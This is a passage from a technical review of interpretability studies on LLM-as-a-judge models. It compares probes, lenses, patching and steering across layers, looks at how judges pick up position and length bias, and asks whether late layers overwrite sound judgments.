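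| Model and problems | Printed verdict | p(YES) | Probe | Probe trained on the other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 |

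On average, AUROC is 0.595 for the printed verdict, 0.797 for p(YES) and 0.870 for the probe. Comparing the probe with the final probabilities instead of the printed verdict therefore removes nearly three quarters of its advantage. INSPECTOR's gains over written scores are hard to interpret because much of them might disappear in the same way.

The remaining advantage is real in five of the six cases, but for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K the two scores are too close to tell apart. A badly placed threshold can't explain the gap, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Surface features of the solutions explain little of it, since removing what seven of them could linearly predict lowered the probe's AUROC by at most 0.035.

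The probe's advantage also matters when people can check only a few answers. When Gulati and Wunder flagged the 5 per cent of Gemma's GSM8K solutions with the lowest scores, the probe caught 39 of the 80 errors and p(YES) caught 21. About half of Llama's MATH solutions were wrong, so 5 per cent of them could contain at most 10.1 per cent of the errors. The probe caught 10.1 per cent of the errors and p(YES) caught 8.0 per cent. Almost every solution that the probe flagged was wrong, compared with about four in five for p(YES).

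The probe was trained on thousands of labelled solutions, while p(YES) needs none. Gulati and Wunder also point out that the probe may track the model's belief about its solution instead of correctness, because the two usually agree. If so, the judge's belief is better graded than its "YES" and "NO" probabilities show. Testing this would require looking separately at solutions where the model's belief is wrong, which the study didn't do.

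### One step at a time

Chen and colleagues' labels for single steps come closer to logical soundness than labels for final answers, since a correct answer is only weak evidence that each inference is valid. They took reference solutions from GSM8K and had GPT-4o rewrite a step with an error, such as a wrong number or an irrelevant connection. This gave 8,000 examples for training and 1,000 for validation. They then gave Llama models the question, the earlier steps and either the correct or the flawed version of the step, and trained a probe on each attention head at the last token.

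The best heads identified flawed steps with up to 85 per cent accuracy, and the most sensitive were mainly in the intermediate layers. Choosing the best of the 1,024 heads in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model could inflate the accuracy, but if every head were guessing, the best would score only about 55 per cent on 1,000 examples. A bigger concern is that the correct steps came from the dataset and the flawed ones from GPT-4o, so a head that responds to GPT-4o's phrasing could score well without detecting any error. The earlier steps were also always correct, so the data contain no case like the marble solution, in which a valid step follows from a false one.

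Chen and colleagues' second experiment is less open to the first objection, because the model wrote all the steps itself. It generated three candidates for each next step, and the researchers kept the one with the highest average of its probability under the model and the confidence of a predictor trained on the selected heads. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of Llama 2 13B from 39.9 to 42.8 per cent. Using the model's own evaluation of each step instead of the predictor gave 38.4, though that version also generated its candidates differently. Llama 2 70B improved from 52.3 to 58.3 per cent, but a majority vote over three solutions reached 59.0. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 85.3 to 84.0 per cent.

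These gains are modest for a predictor built on heads that seemed to detect 85 per cent of flawed steps. In many cases all three candidates may have been wrong, so choosing among them could not help. The artificial errors may also have been easier to detect than the ones models make themselves.

### Does soundness become harder to read near the output?

All of this evidence concerns information inside the model, but not necessarily in its middle layers. Gulati and Wunder don't report the depth of their 32 heads. Li and colleagues describe evaluative information as strongest in the middle-to-upper layers, but their curves don't show a clear late loss for logicality. For Qwen3-1.7B on MATH, the information was most pronounced around layers 17 and 27 of 28, and probes on the compressed hidden states became more accurate towards the top. Accuracy for factuality and semantic consistency also peaked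 in the upper layers. This resembles the plateau that Xie, Zhao and colleagues found with rubric-based verdicts in the same model.

The layers that INSPECTOR's search selected are a poorer guide. The best configurations for separating high from low logicality used layer 24 of Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, layer 18 of the same model on MATH, and layer 3 of the 16 in Llama-3.2-1B on GPQA. There were only about a hundred training answers for GSM8K and GPQA, so much of the selection may be due to chance.

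Chen and colleagues compared their heads with a probe on the last layer, but only on whole answers to factual and common-sense questions. Their predictor had the higher AUROC in all twelve comparisons, across three Llama models and four datasets. For Llama 2 13B, the difference was largest on WikiQA (0.934 against 0.868) and smallest on CommonsenseQA (0.891 against 0.885). The selected heads supplied as many numbers as one hidden state, so the number of inputs doesn't explain the difference. But Chen and colleagues used labels to pick those heads from the whole network, and that selection may have helped as much as the heads' depth. The result also doesn't show that the heads would do better on steps in a mathematical argument.

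The clearest sign that judgments are lost in the later layers comes from an older study, *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024). It probed Llama-2-7B on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures. The model reasoned in writing before declaring a proposition true or false, and the probes predicted the correct answer at the end of each sentence. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, but in the last two steps, those on the middle layers were more accurate than those on the later layers.

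This drop would fit partial erasure, but even the best probes were only about 67 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and the result comes from one model and one dataset. The model was also solving a puzzle rather than grading someone else's solution.

Xie, Guo and colleagues turned the disagreement between layers into a measure of confidence. At the position of the answer, they applied the logit lens to every layer and took the more probable of "True" and "False" as that layer's prediction, $\hat y_\ell$. *Internal consistency* is the share of earlier layers that agree with the last:

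$$\text{IC} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_\ell = \hat y_L\}$$

Some layers favoured one answer whatever the question, so the researchers balanced each layer's predictions across the dataset before counting how many earlier layers matched the final answer. In one puzzle, the model had to decide whether Polly, a "jompus", is amenable. In one solution, Mistral-7B followed the stated rules to the right answer, and 87.5 per cent of the earlier layers matched it. In another, the model invented the rule that jompuses are impuses and reached the wrong answer, which 65.6 per cent of the earlier layers matched. Across the study's models and datasets, this share, called internal consistency, was typically lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Asking the models to reason in writing also lowered it.

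Lower agreement between layers suggests that an answer is less certain, but it doesn't show that the layers that disagree with the output are right. Xie, Guo and colleagues used agreement to weight votes among 40 sampled solutions to each question. With ordinary step-by-step prompts, this raised average accuracy by 0.6 to 1.7 points over an unweighted vote. They also tried weighting each vote by the gap between the last layer's probabilities for its top two tokens, which was 0.2 to 1.2 points less accurate than weighting by agreement. But when the prompt broke the problem into simpler questions, weighting by the gap did slightly better for three of the four models. The inner layers therefore added little to the information in the final probabilities, unless the researchers also used labelled answers to learn a weight for each layer.

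Xie, Guo and colleagues suspect that later layers underuse the results of middle-layer computation. They found that attention to the question and the written reasoning was concentrated in the middle layers, while the feed-forward components most aligned with the final answer were concentrated in the later layers. This mismatch fits their explanation but doesn't show that any information was lost between the middle and later layers.

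### Four meanings of "more stable"

Li and colleagues present hidden states as a more reliable basis for evaluation than prompting, which they criticise as sensitive to prompt design. But a reading of hidden states can be stable in at least four respects: across neighbouring layers, prompt wording and format, repeated runs, and datasets. Stability in one respect doesn't imply stability in another.

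A score is stable across neighbouring layers if it changes little when read from layer 19 instead of layer 20. Xie, Guo and colleagues report that early layers were noisy and that agreement with the final answer increased markedly in the middle layers and again in the last ones. But agreement with the last layer tends to rise near the end anyway, so this pattern doesn't show that the middle layers are steadier. None of these four studies compared changes in a soundness score between adjacent middle layers with changes in the final logits. A steady reading may also be uninformative. On PrOntoQA, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" more than 90 per cent of the probability regardless of the question.

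The claim that hidden states are steadier than outputs when a prompt's wording or format changes is mostly an inference. Li and colleagues probed each aspect with a single form of prompt, so their results can't show how the probes respond to a different one. Chen and colleagues compared two wordings of a correct answer about how bears protect themselves in a fight, and the heads' predictions barely changed at any depth. The predictions changed considerably in the intermediate layers when the answer was wrong. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one question, and the researchers reworded the answer rather than the instruction to the judge.

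Gulati and Wunder tested their probes on GSM8K problems with new names and numbers. The probes' AUROC changed by −0.023 to +0.029, while the AUROC of Qwen2.5's p(YES) fell from 0.873 to 0.783. With only 100 problem templates, the uncertainty is about ±0.1, so even the fall in p(YES)'s AUROC could be due to chance. None of these four studies varied the judge's instructions or answer format while comparing middle layers with final logits, although changing the format can alter a judge's scores.

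Probe scores are more stable than written ratings across repeated runs because a frozen model computes the same hidden states for the same prompt, apart from small numerical differences, so a fixed probe returns the same score. A written rating can vary because the model samples it at random, and Li and colleagues sampled theirs at a temperature of 0.6. But the final logits are as repeatable as the hidden states, so using p(YES) or an expected score removes this variation equally well. None of these four studies compared middle layers with final logits across repeated runs on the same solutions, and there is little reason to expect a difference.

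Probes do add some variation of their own, because retraining one can change its scores. In Gulati and Wunder's study, the AUROCs of probes that differed only in their random starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.014. Most of the gains over p(YES) are large by comparison, but Gemma's gain on GSM8K is only 0.030.

The most direct evidence concerns stability across datasets, and it mostly goes against trained probes. When Gulati and Wunder trained a probe on one collection and tested it on the other, its AUROC was 0.040 to 0.270 lower than that of a probe trained on the target collection in all six cases. In five of the six, the transferred probe also did worse than p(YES). The collections also differed in the numerical precision of the model's weights and the permitted length of solutions, so the change of problems may not explain the whole drop. The depth of the heads is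 unknown, so this comparison is between internal activations in general and the final output, rather than middle layers specifically. None of these four studies used a trained probe to compare middle layers specifically with final logits across datasets.

INSPECTOR's probes transferred unevenly between datasets. The logicality probe for Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.837 on MATH when trained on MATH, but 0.629 when trained on GSM8K. On GSM8K, its score fell from 0.728 when trained on GSM8K to 0.272 when trained on MATH, well below what always answering "low" would score. Li and colleagues describe the transfer of high-or-low judgments as comparable to their results within one dataset, but these scores don't support that.

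Xie, Guo and colleagues' layer weights transferred much better. Weights learned on PrOntoQA gave nearly the same results on the other three tasks as weights learned on each task separately, with average accuracy differing by at most 0.2 points. The method learns only one number per layer and uses the model's own output matrix to read each layer, so it has far less opportunity than a probe on thousands of activations to learn features specific to one dataset.

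## Experiments that change hidden states and watch the verdict

A probe can find a good judgment in a hidden state even if that judgment has no effect on what the judge prints. Researchers test whether a state affects the verdict by changing it while the model is running. Mukherjee and Sitaram did this with 41 of their judges, and three other studies have traced or steered the computation behind ratings.

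### Three ways to interfere with a judgment

Suppose a judge has to choose between two answers to "How do I get limescale out of my kettle?" Answer A is a one-line instruction to boil vinegar and water in it. Answer B is three neat paragraphs recommending dish soap, and the judge prints "B".

For activation patching, we first swap the answers so that the long one is A. The judge prints "A", again choosing the long answer. We then rerun the original prompt, but after layer 20 we replace the hidden state at the score position with the one from the swapped run, and run the remaining layers. If the judge now prints "A", the state at layer 20 was enough to determine the verdict, even though the later layers could still attend to the original text at every other position. If it still prints "B", either the decision hadn't reached the score position by layer 20 or later layers replaced it.

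*Ablation* removes something. We can set the output of one attention head to zero, or take a direction $u$ of length one out of the hidden state:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

If $u$ tracks length and the judge now switches to the vinegar, its verdict depended on that direction. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes ablation as a test of whether a component is necessary, whereas our patch tested whether a state was sufficient. Removing any part of a network can damage it, so a fair test also removes random parts of the same size.

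*Steering* adds a direction instead, with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

With $h = (3, 1)$ and $u = (1, 0)$, ablation gives $(0, 1)$. Steering with $\alpha = -2$ gives $(1, 1)$, which weakens the preference for length without removing it.

Unlike a probe, patching shows whether the difference between the two runs affects the verdict, but not what that difference consists of. It transfers the judge's assessment of the vinegar together with its bias toward long answers. It also fails on a judge that always picks the first answer, because that judge prints "A" in both runs and the two verdicts don't differ.

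### Verdicts that settle before a lens can read them

Mukherjee and Sitaram patched each judge at ten depths, using the swapped run as the source, on 8 to 12 pairs of answers. They defined a judge's *causal decision depth* as the shallowest depth at which the patch flipped more than half of the verdicts. The median was 0.58 of the way through the network, or about layer 23 of 40. A lens first matched the final verdict at a median depth of 0.91, or about layer 36. The causal decision depth was shallower than the lens depth in 34 of the 39 judges that had both measurements. Two more judges had no causal decision depth because the patch never flipped more than half of their verdicts.

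A state can determine the verdict before the lens can show it, because the lens measures only the directions that the output matrix uses. Suppose a state has two entries $(m, v)$, the lens reads only $v$, and a positive $v$ means "A". At layer 23 the state is $(2, 0)$, so the lens shows a tie. A later layer then adds $m$ to $v$, which gives $(2, 2)$ and the verdict "A". If we patch in $(-2, 0)$ at layer 23, the lens still shows a tie there, but the same later layer produces $(-2, -2)$ and the judge prints "B".

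The tuned lens could in principle find $m$. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that the middle layers may hold the verdict in a form that no linear reading can recover yet. For instance, the hidden states $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ might both lead to "A", and $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ to "B". No straight line separates these two groups, but a feed-forward network can. This would explain why, on easy items, the tuned lens found the verdict no earlier than the logit lens. But the tuned lens may have been trained on too few verdicts to learn the translation. Training a probe at each depth to predict the judge's own verdict, instead of the human label, would help distinguish these explanations.

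These results count against one version of the overwriting hypothesis. The late layers mostly followed the state patched in at 0.58 of depth. If they had discarded the state they received and computed a new verdict from the text, the patch wouldn't have flipped anything. But the patch changes the judge's preference whether or not that preference is sound, so a judge that favours long answers would show the same early decision depth as one that picks good ones.

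The measurements are too coarse to identify a single layer. The ten depths tested in a 40-layer judge are about four layers apart, and a depth passes if patches flip the verdict in at least five of eight pairs. A depth with a true flip rate of 40 per cent would still pass about one time in six. Because the decision depth is the shallowest one to pass, these chance passes tend to make it look earlier than it is. The gap between 0.58 and 0.91 spans about three steps of the grid, and it appeared in most judges and with three random seeds. The order of the two depths is therefore fairly reliable, but a difference as small as 0.58 versus 0.65 would not be meaningful.

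When a judge scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed much later, at 0.9 to 1.0 of depth. The judges in Lai and colleagues' study also rated single answers, and they agreed best with people at about 0.63 to 0.94 of depth. If those judges also decide late, the last layers can still change a rating after a good reading is available, which leaves more room for late harm than in comparisons. But a late decision doesn't prove harm, because the margin between "3" and "4" can be so small that even a helpful late update changes the rating.

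### Removing the preference for position and length

Mukherjee and Sitaram also looked for the parts of a judge that make it favour an answer for its position. They ranked attention heads by their effect on this bias. Removing the top heads reduced the bias by 33 to 54 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for random heads. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on other benchmarks, by 51 per cent.

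Length bias lay along a direction in the hidden states. When the researchers removed that direction, their measure of the bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers, but the judges agreed with people no more often than before.

If the overwriting hypothesis were true, we would expect removing the length bias to improve the verdicts. Suppose the judge's preference were the sum of a sound judgment and a bias toward length. In the kettle example, the sound judgment might favour the vinegar by 1 while length favours the soap by 2. Without the length bias, the judge would choose the vinegar. The lack of improvement suggests that the bias was not hiding a sound judgment, at least not one in a form that the rest of the network could turn into a verdict. Alternatively, because longer answers are somewhat better in many collections, removing the bias may have lost the judges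 some correct verdicts there and gained them others on adversarial pairs.

Steering along the bias directions flipped about 67 per cent of verdicts. It also had more effect at later layers, with a slope of 0.13 at 20 per cent of depth, 0.47 at 50 per cent and 1.70 at 90 per cent. The late layers may dampen part of what earlier layers write, or the directions found late in the network may be closer to the ones that the output matrix reads.

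None of these experiments showed that a judge uses the direction its probe found, as Mukherjee and Sitaram acknowledge. One way to test this would be to remove that direction. When Maiya and colleagues tried this with their own probes, the verdicts barely changed.

### A shared evaluator with separate outputs

A language model used as a judge can contradict itself when only the answer format changes. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus and colleagues trace such contradictions to the parts of the network that turn a judgment into an answer in a particular format.

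They studied five models on five tasks: grammar, logical entailment, sentence similarity, the sentiment of reviews and the helpfulness of answers. For each task they paired inputs with opposite labels, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence of the same length in tokens. They then estimated how much each connection between a sending component $S$ and a receiving component $R$ contributed to the difference in expected score:

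$$\text{score}(S \to R) = (S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla R$$

The gradient $\nabla R$ estimates how much the expected score would change if $R$'s input changed slightly. With this estimate, the researchers could rank the roughly 1.46 million candidate connections in Gemma-3-12B without patching each one. They then checked the ranking by patching. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in expected score.

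Feldhus and colleagues ranked connections separately for ratings and for yes-or-no style answers on the same inputs. They call the overlap the *latent evaluator* and the rest *task formatters*. The overlap between tasks was concentrated in the middle-to-late layers. Zeroing the evaluator's components ruined the ratings, and in four of the five models it usually harmed answers to factual questions less than zeroing random components did. Doing less harm than random zeroing is a low bar, since Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical knowledge questions fell from 78 to 48 per cent without the evaluator's components and to 20 per cent without random ones.

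If the evaluator holds a judgment that doesn't depend on format, copying that judgment from a run in one format into a run in another should change the second run's answer. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the evaluator's activations while a model gave a top rating, then inserted them into a run that would otherwise have ended in a negative label. The table shows the percentage of runs that switched to the positive label.

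| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0 | 91.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Entailment | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | not given | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Sentiment | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Helpfulness | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2 | 7.7 | 5.3 |

The transfer worked in more than half of the runs for only seven of the 24 combinations, five of them from a single model. Six of the grammar and helpfulness figures are based on 26 or fewer pairs. In the opposite direction, activations from a confident positive label raised the predicted rating to 4 or 5 in fewer than 7 per cent of pairs for 22 of 24 combinations.

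Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to the formatters, which they think often can't process a pattern from another format. They acknowledge that the evaluator's activations may depend on the format instead, but consider this less likely because steering works across tasks. For example, steering with a direction taken from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's average entailment score from 2.75 to 4.94. On Gemma-3-12B, random directions of the same size lowered the scores, so the effect wasn't due merely to disturbing the hidden states.

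Some of the steering results also count against the explanation given for them. A direction taken from yes-or-no answers about similarity failed to raise similarity ratings reliably, and Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from 2.86 to 2.08. The formatter for ratings was intact, so steering a format-independent judgment should have raised them. Steering did succeed across tasks, but those results show strong control over the output and little sign of better judgment. The standard deviation of Qwen2.5-7B's entailment scores after steering was only 0.05, because the model gave nearly every item a 5.

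The circuits don't divide cleanly by depth either. In Gemma-3-12B's grammar circuit, the three attention heads common to both formats are in the last three of 48 layers, while the heads specific to ratings are spread from layer 6 to layer 44. A shared evaluator followed by separate output branches therefore doesn't describe this circuit's attention heads well, though it may fit the feed-forward components better.

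Feldhus and colleagues write that the formatters "overwrite that geometry" at the end. They base this on a correlational logit-lens reading, in which digits or "true" and "false" replace words such as "confirm" and "identical". Replacing a word for approval with a "5" needn't lose anything. They also compared the last layer's expected score with a reading from a single direction inside the evaluator, and the expected score correlated better with human labels in 13 of 15 cases. The inner reading came from a late layer in at least one model (layer 45 in Gemma-3-12B), so we can learn little from this comparison about the middle layers. But it provides no evidence that the final formatting stage makes a good ranking worse.

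### Following one error through two summary judges

Vasava and Jiang followed a single inserted error from the text to the rating. Suppose a judge gives a news summary a 4, and a 2 once someone in it has the wrong name. The researchers ran the judge on the faulty summary, restored the activations from the correct one at a single place, and measured how much of the original rating came back:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{faulty}}}{X_{\text{correct}} - X_{\text{faulty}}}$$

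For patches at the position where the rating appears, $X$ was the logit of the original rating minus the logit of the lower one. An effect of 1 means the patch fully restored the difference, and 0 means it left the difference unchanged.

In both judges, Themis and Prometheus, feed-forward layers 0 to 5 registered the error at the changed word. Attention then moved the information to the final token, mainly in layers 13 to 15 of 32 in Themis and over a wider range in Prometheus. From about layer 17, feed-forward layers built up the rating. Earlier work found a similar route for facts. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, early feed-forward layers process a fact, such as the Space Needle's location, at the words that name the subject, and attention later moves it to the final token.

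Vasava and Jiang also switched off each of the 1,024 attention heads in turn. In Themis, layers 10 and 11, about a third of the way through the network, contained 30 per cent of the heads whose removal had a marked effect, nearly five times their share of all heads. Some of these heads lowered the rating in response to the error, and the rating recovered without them, while others kept it up. No single head above layer 15 had much effect in either judge.

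The late layers contributed a great deal to the judgment. In Themis, the feed-forward part of the last layer had the largest effect of all, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the last layer mainly degrades the judgment. Themis's base model, Llama-3-8B, showed the same routing and nearly the same average effect in feed-forward layers above layer 15 (0.131, against 0.125 in Themis). Training Themis as a judge had mainly weakened the feed-forward effects below layer 15 at the final position.

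Prometheus is the exception. Restoring the last layer's feed-forward output from the correct summary moved its rating further away from the original. On a second collection of summaries, the effect was between −0.07 and −0.15, compared with +0.26 to +0.50 in Themis. An effect of −0.1 means that if the logit difference is +2 for the correct summary and −2 for the faulty one, patching the last layer gives −2.4. The last layer therefore weakens the distinction made in earlier layers, but only by about a tenth. The study didn't compare the ratings with human ones, so this weakening may even make them better calibrated.

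Vasava and Jiang kept only pairs whose rating changed, so their study provides little evidence about lost judgments. If a judge's early layers encoded an error and its later layers lost that information, the rating would stay the same and the pair would be excluded. Applying the same tracing to the discarded pairs would show whether that happens.

### Pushing a judge into bias and out of it

Labels attached to an answer can also change its score. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested seven such biases in seven judges that rate answers from 1 to 10. Some tests left the answer unchanged and only added a label, such as the prefix "GPT-2:" or a claim that 87 per cent of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Others altered the text slightly, such as by adding a few words or citations, but were meant to preserve its content.

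The researchers compared the final token's hidden states with and without the cue in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. They derived a direction for each bias from pairs whose score had moved by at least two points. These directions became more distinct with depth. Adding one to a single layer made the judge score an unaltered answer as if the cue were there. Subtracting it from a biased run restored the original score. Random directions of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

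The restored scores suggest that the cue shifted the judge's assessment without destroying it, since the remaining layers could still produce the original rating. But because the cue had lowered the scores, an intervention that simply raises scores could also produce some of this recovery. Xu and colleagues tried to rule this out by swapping directions between bias types. Their original score is only the judge's score without the cue, so restoring it makes the judge more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

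Xu and colleagues steered at layers 15 to 31, wherever biased and unbiased runs were easiest to separate. That choice doesn't show where the bias enters the model. They claim only that their directions are sufficient to control biased scoring, and leave open whether the judge's bias normally works through them. On three unseen benchmarks, a simple predictor of lowered scores based on these directions reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a predictor that used the text.

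### Where the bias enters

Mukherjee and Sitaram measured the effect of removing each component and found that the effects peaked at layer 18. They compared this with *direct logit attribution*, a common method that calculates how much each component's update to the residual stream contributes directly to the verdict's logits. Those contributions peaked at layer 30, so this method would have placed the bias close to the output. The rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.31.

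The difference arises because 82 per cent of the biased effect was indirect. A component at layer 18 changes the input to later components, which then write most of the biased verdict into the logits. The removals suggest that the late layers were mostly working from a state that was already biased. Someone who looked only at the logits might think that the late layers had overwritten a good verdict.

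For comparisons between two answers, this favors the explanation that bias enters by the middle of the network and is then carried through to the output. It also explains why the logit lens showed no layer with the right verdicts on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. The probes suggest that a sound judgment may still exist beside the biased one, but the judge seems to leave it unused rather than replace it in the late layers. I put less weight on this explanation for single ratings, because the decision forms so near the output and the last layer of Prometheus works against the earlier ones.

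A more decisive experiment would start with adversarial pairs that a judge gets wrong. One could steer a middle layer towards the human preference, along the direction that a probe has found, and follow the change through the remaining layers. If the change faded before the last layer, the late layers would be erasing it. If it survived in the last hidden state but the verdict stayed wrong, the output matrix would not be converting it into the right verdict. If the verdict became right on new pairs, and the judge had not merely started favouring shorter answers, the experiment would show that the late layers can carry a sound judgment when they receive one.

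## The view that middle layers encode content and late layers prepare the output

A common account of transformers is that the middle layers work out what a text means and the late layers turn the result into the next token. If this is right, then in a model used to judge answers, the quality of an answer should be easiest to read from the middle of the network, and the next token from the end.

Under this view, quality should become readable before the digit does, then less readable as the model prepares its output. Only the later decline would support the idea that late layers overwrite a judgment. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than evaluation, and it supports the predicted order much better than the predicted decline.

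### Embeddings from every layer

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of depths. It tested each layer's hidden states as embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts, on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token, and BERT, which learned to fill in missing words. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

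Skean and colleagues explain this by compression. Let $p_i$ be the share of the token vectors' total squared length that lies along their $i$-th principal direction. The *prompt entropy* is then

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy is 1.39 if four directions have equal shares, but only 0.17 if one has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each. In Pythia the entropy dips sharply in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues interpret as the model discarding noise while keeping what matters.

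They attribute the dip to next-token training, and image models offer a test of this. In four image models with other training objectives, accuracy kept rising until the last layers. AIM, which predicts the patches of an image one after another, had both the dip and its best accuracy in the middle layers. This suggests that preparing the next output lowers accuracy in the late layers, although the five models differ in more than their objective.

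Compression seems a weaker explanation, because BERT's middle layers also outperform its last one even though its entropy stays high throughout. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) confirms the dip, but reports that embeddings at about 40 to 60 per cent of depth captured meaning poorly and depended heavily on which words two texts shared. Meaning separated cleanly only in later layers. If a judge's middle layers have the same weakness, a rating read from them might favour an answer that merely repeats the question's words.

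The drop at the last layer may also overstate what the model has lost, because clustering and reranking compare texts by the distance between their embeddings. Suppose one entry of an embedding is 1 or −1 depending on the topic, and a late layer adds a second entry that is 5 or −5 depending on the next word. Two texts on the same topic with different next words are then 10 apart, while two texts on different topics with the same next word are 2 apart. Clustering would group the texts by next word, but a probe could still recover the topic perfectly from the first entry.

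### Results that are readable before their token

Addition is closer to rating, because the output is a number. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) gave LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct prompts such as "Calculate: 312+195 = " and read the hidden states at the position before the answer. At each of the 32 layers, a linear probe was used to identify the sum among nearby numbers, such as 500 to 509. The probes were little better than chance up to layer 8, improved sharply around layer 16 and were nearly perfect from layer 19.

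With the logit lens, the correct token first reached the top rank later, between layers 23 and 31, on 1,000 problems with three-digit sums. Yan's results section gives 30 as the most common layer, while the analysis gives 28. By either figure, the sum was readable well before the output matrix ranked it first.

The probes may make this gap look larger than it is. A probe needs only the last digit to tell 507 from 508, but the model needs all three digits to output the right token. The probes Yan trained on individual digits became reliably accurate only after about layer 28, though each had fewer training examples.

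The sum stayed readable up to the last layer, but an intermediate step became harder to detect. Probes for a carry into the hundreds place were most accurate at layers 19 and 20, then became noticeably less accurate before partly recovering. Yan suggests that newer information partly obscures older information that the next step no longer requires. Similarly, a model judging an answer could lose an intermediate finding, such as a wrong date, while keeping the overall assessment that the finding influenced.

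*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) examines much larger models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Like *Silent Dissent*, it uses a lens that corrects each hidden state with an average Jacobian. In this paper, the average covers effects on the current position and all later ones, so the lens can reveal words that the model may produce later but isn't about to output.

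This lens returned mostly noise in the first third of the network. Between about 38 and 92 per cent of depth, it returned abstract and fairly persistent concepts. Gurnee and colleagues call this band the *workspace*. In the last few layers, the readings switched to the next token. In one test, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly". Partway through "crookedly", the top reading was "orange" across a range of layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers.

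This shows the content-then-output pattern very clearly. But the lens ranks words against one another, so "edly" can replace "orange" at the top of the ranking even if the hidden state still encodes "orange".

It is also unclear how much a judge relies on this workspace. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a band of layers, performance collapsed on multi-step reasoning but barely fell on classifying the sentiment of a text or the acceptability of a sentence. A judge that rates an answer on general impression may therefore make little use of the workspace, while one that must first solve the problem probably depends on it.

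### Promoting, suppressing and adjusting confidence

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their prediction accuracy, except when the change involved the first layer or, in Pythia, the last. From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages, running from the early layers to the late ones: the model joins tokens into words and names, builds up features of the text, converts the features into predictions, and sharpens the predictions.

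Two kinds of neuron mark the last two stages. *Prediction neurons*, which strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, appear around the middle of the network and are most common at about 85 per cent of its depth. *Suppression neurons*, which strongly lower the logits of a few tokens, outnumber prediction neurons in the final layers. Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative. It comes from ordinary text and models of at most 6.9 billion parameters.

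Some last-layer neurons adjust confidence instead. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes *entropy neurons*, which have large weights but write mostly in directions that have little direct effect on the logits. They can still affect the logits through normalisation. For example, if the hidden state is $(3, 4, 0)$ and only the first two entries directly affect the logits, dividing by its length of 5 turns those entries into 0.6 and 0.8. If a neuron adds 12 to the third entry, the length becomes 13 and the first two entries shrink to 0.23 and 0.31. The gap between the logits narrows, so the model becomes less confident without changing its preferred token. The paper also describes *token frequency neurons*, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to how common the token is. In a model used as a judge, these might pull uncertain ratings towards common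 digits, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Late layers also help choose the answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to tasks with fixed options, such as the letters A to D or "positive" and "negative". The valid options usually reached the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the choice between them came in the second half. On sentiment questions, Pythia-6.9B favoured "positive" on average until the last layer. The tuned lens is trained to match the final prediction, so if anything it should make a choice look earlier than it is.

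Gupta and colleagues confirmed part of this by patching the hidden state from a sentiment question into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when they patched a later one, it answered "positive" or "negative". This shows at which layer the model narrows its output to a set of options, but not at which layer it selects one of them.

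### How sharpening can hide a graded judgment

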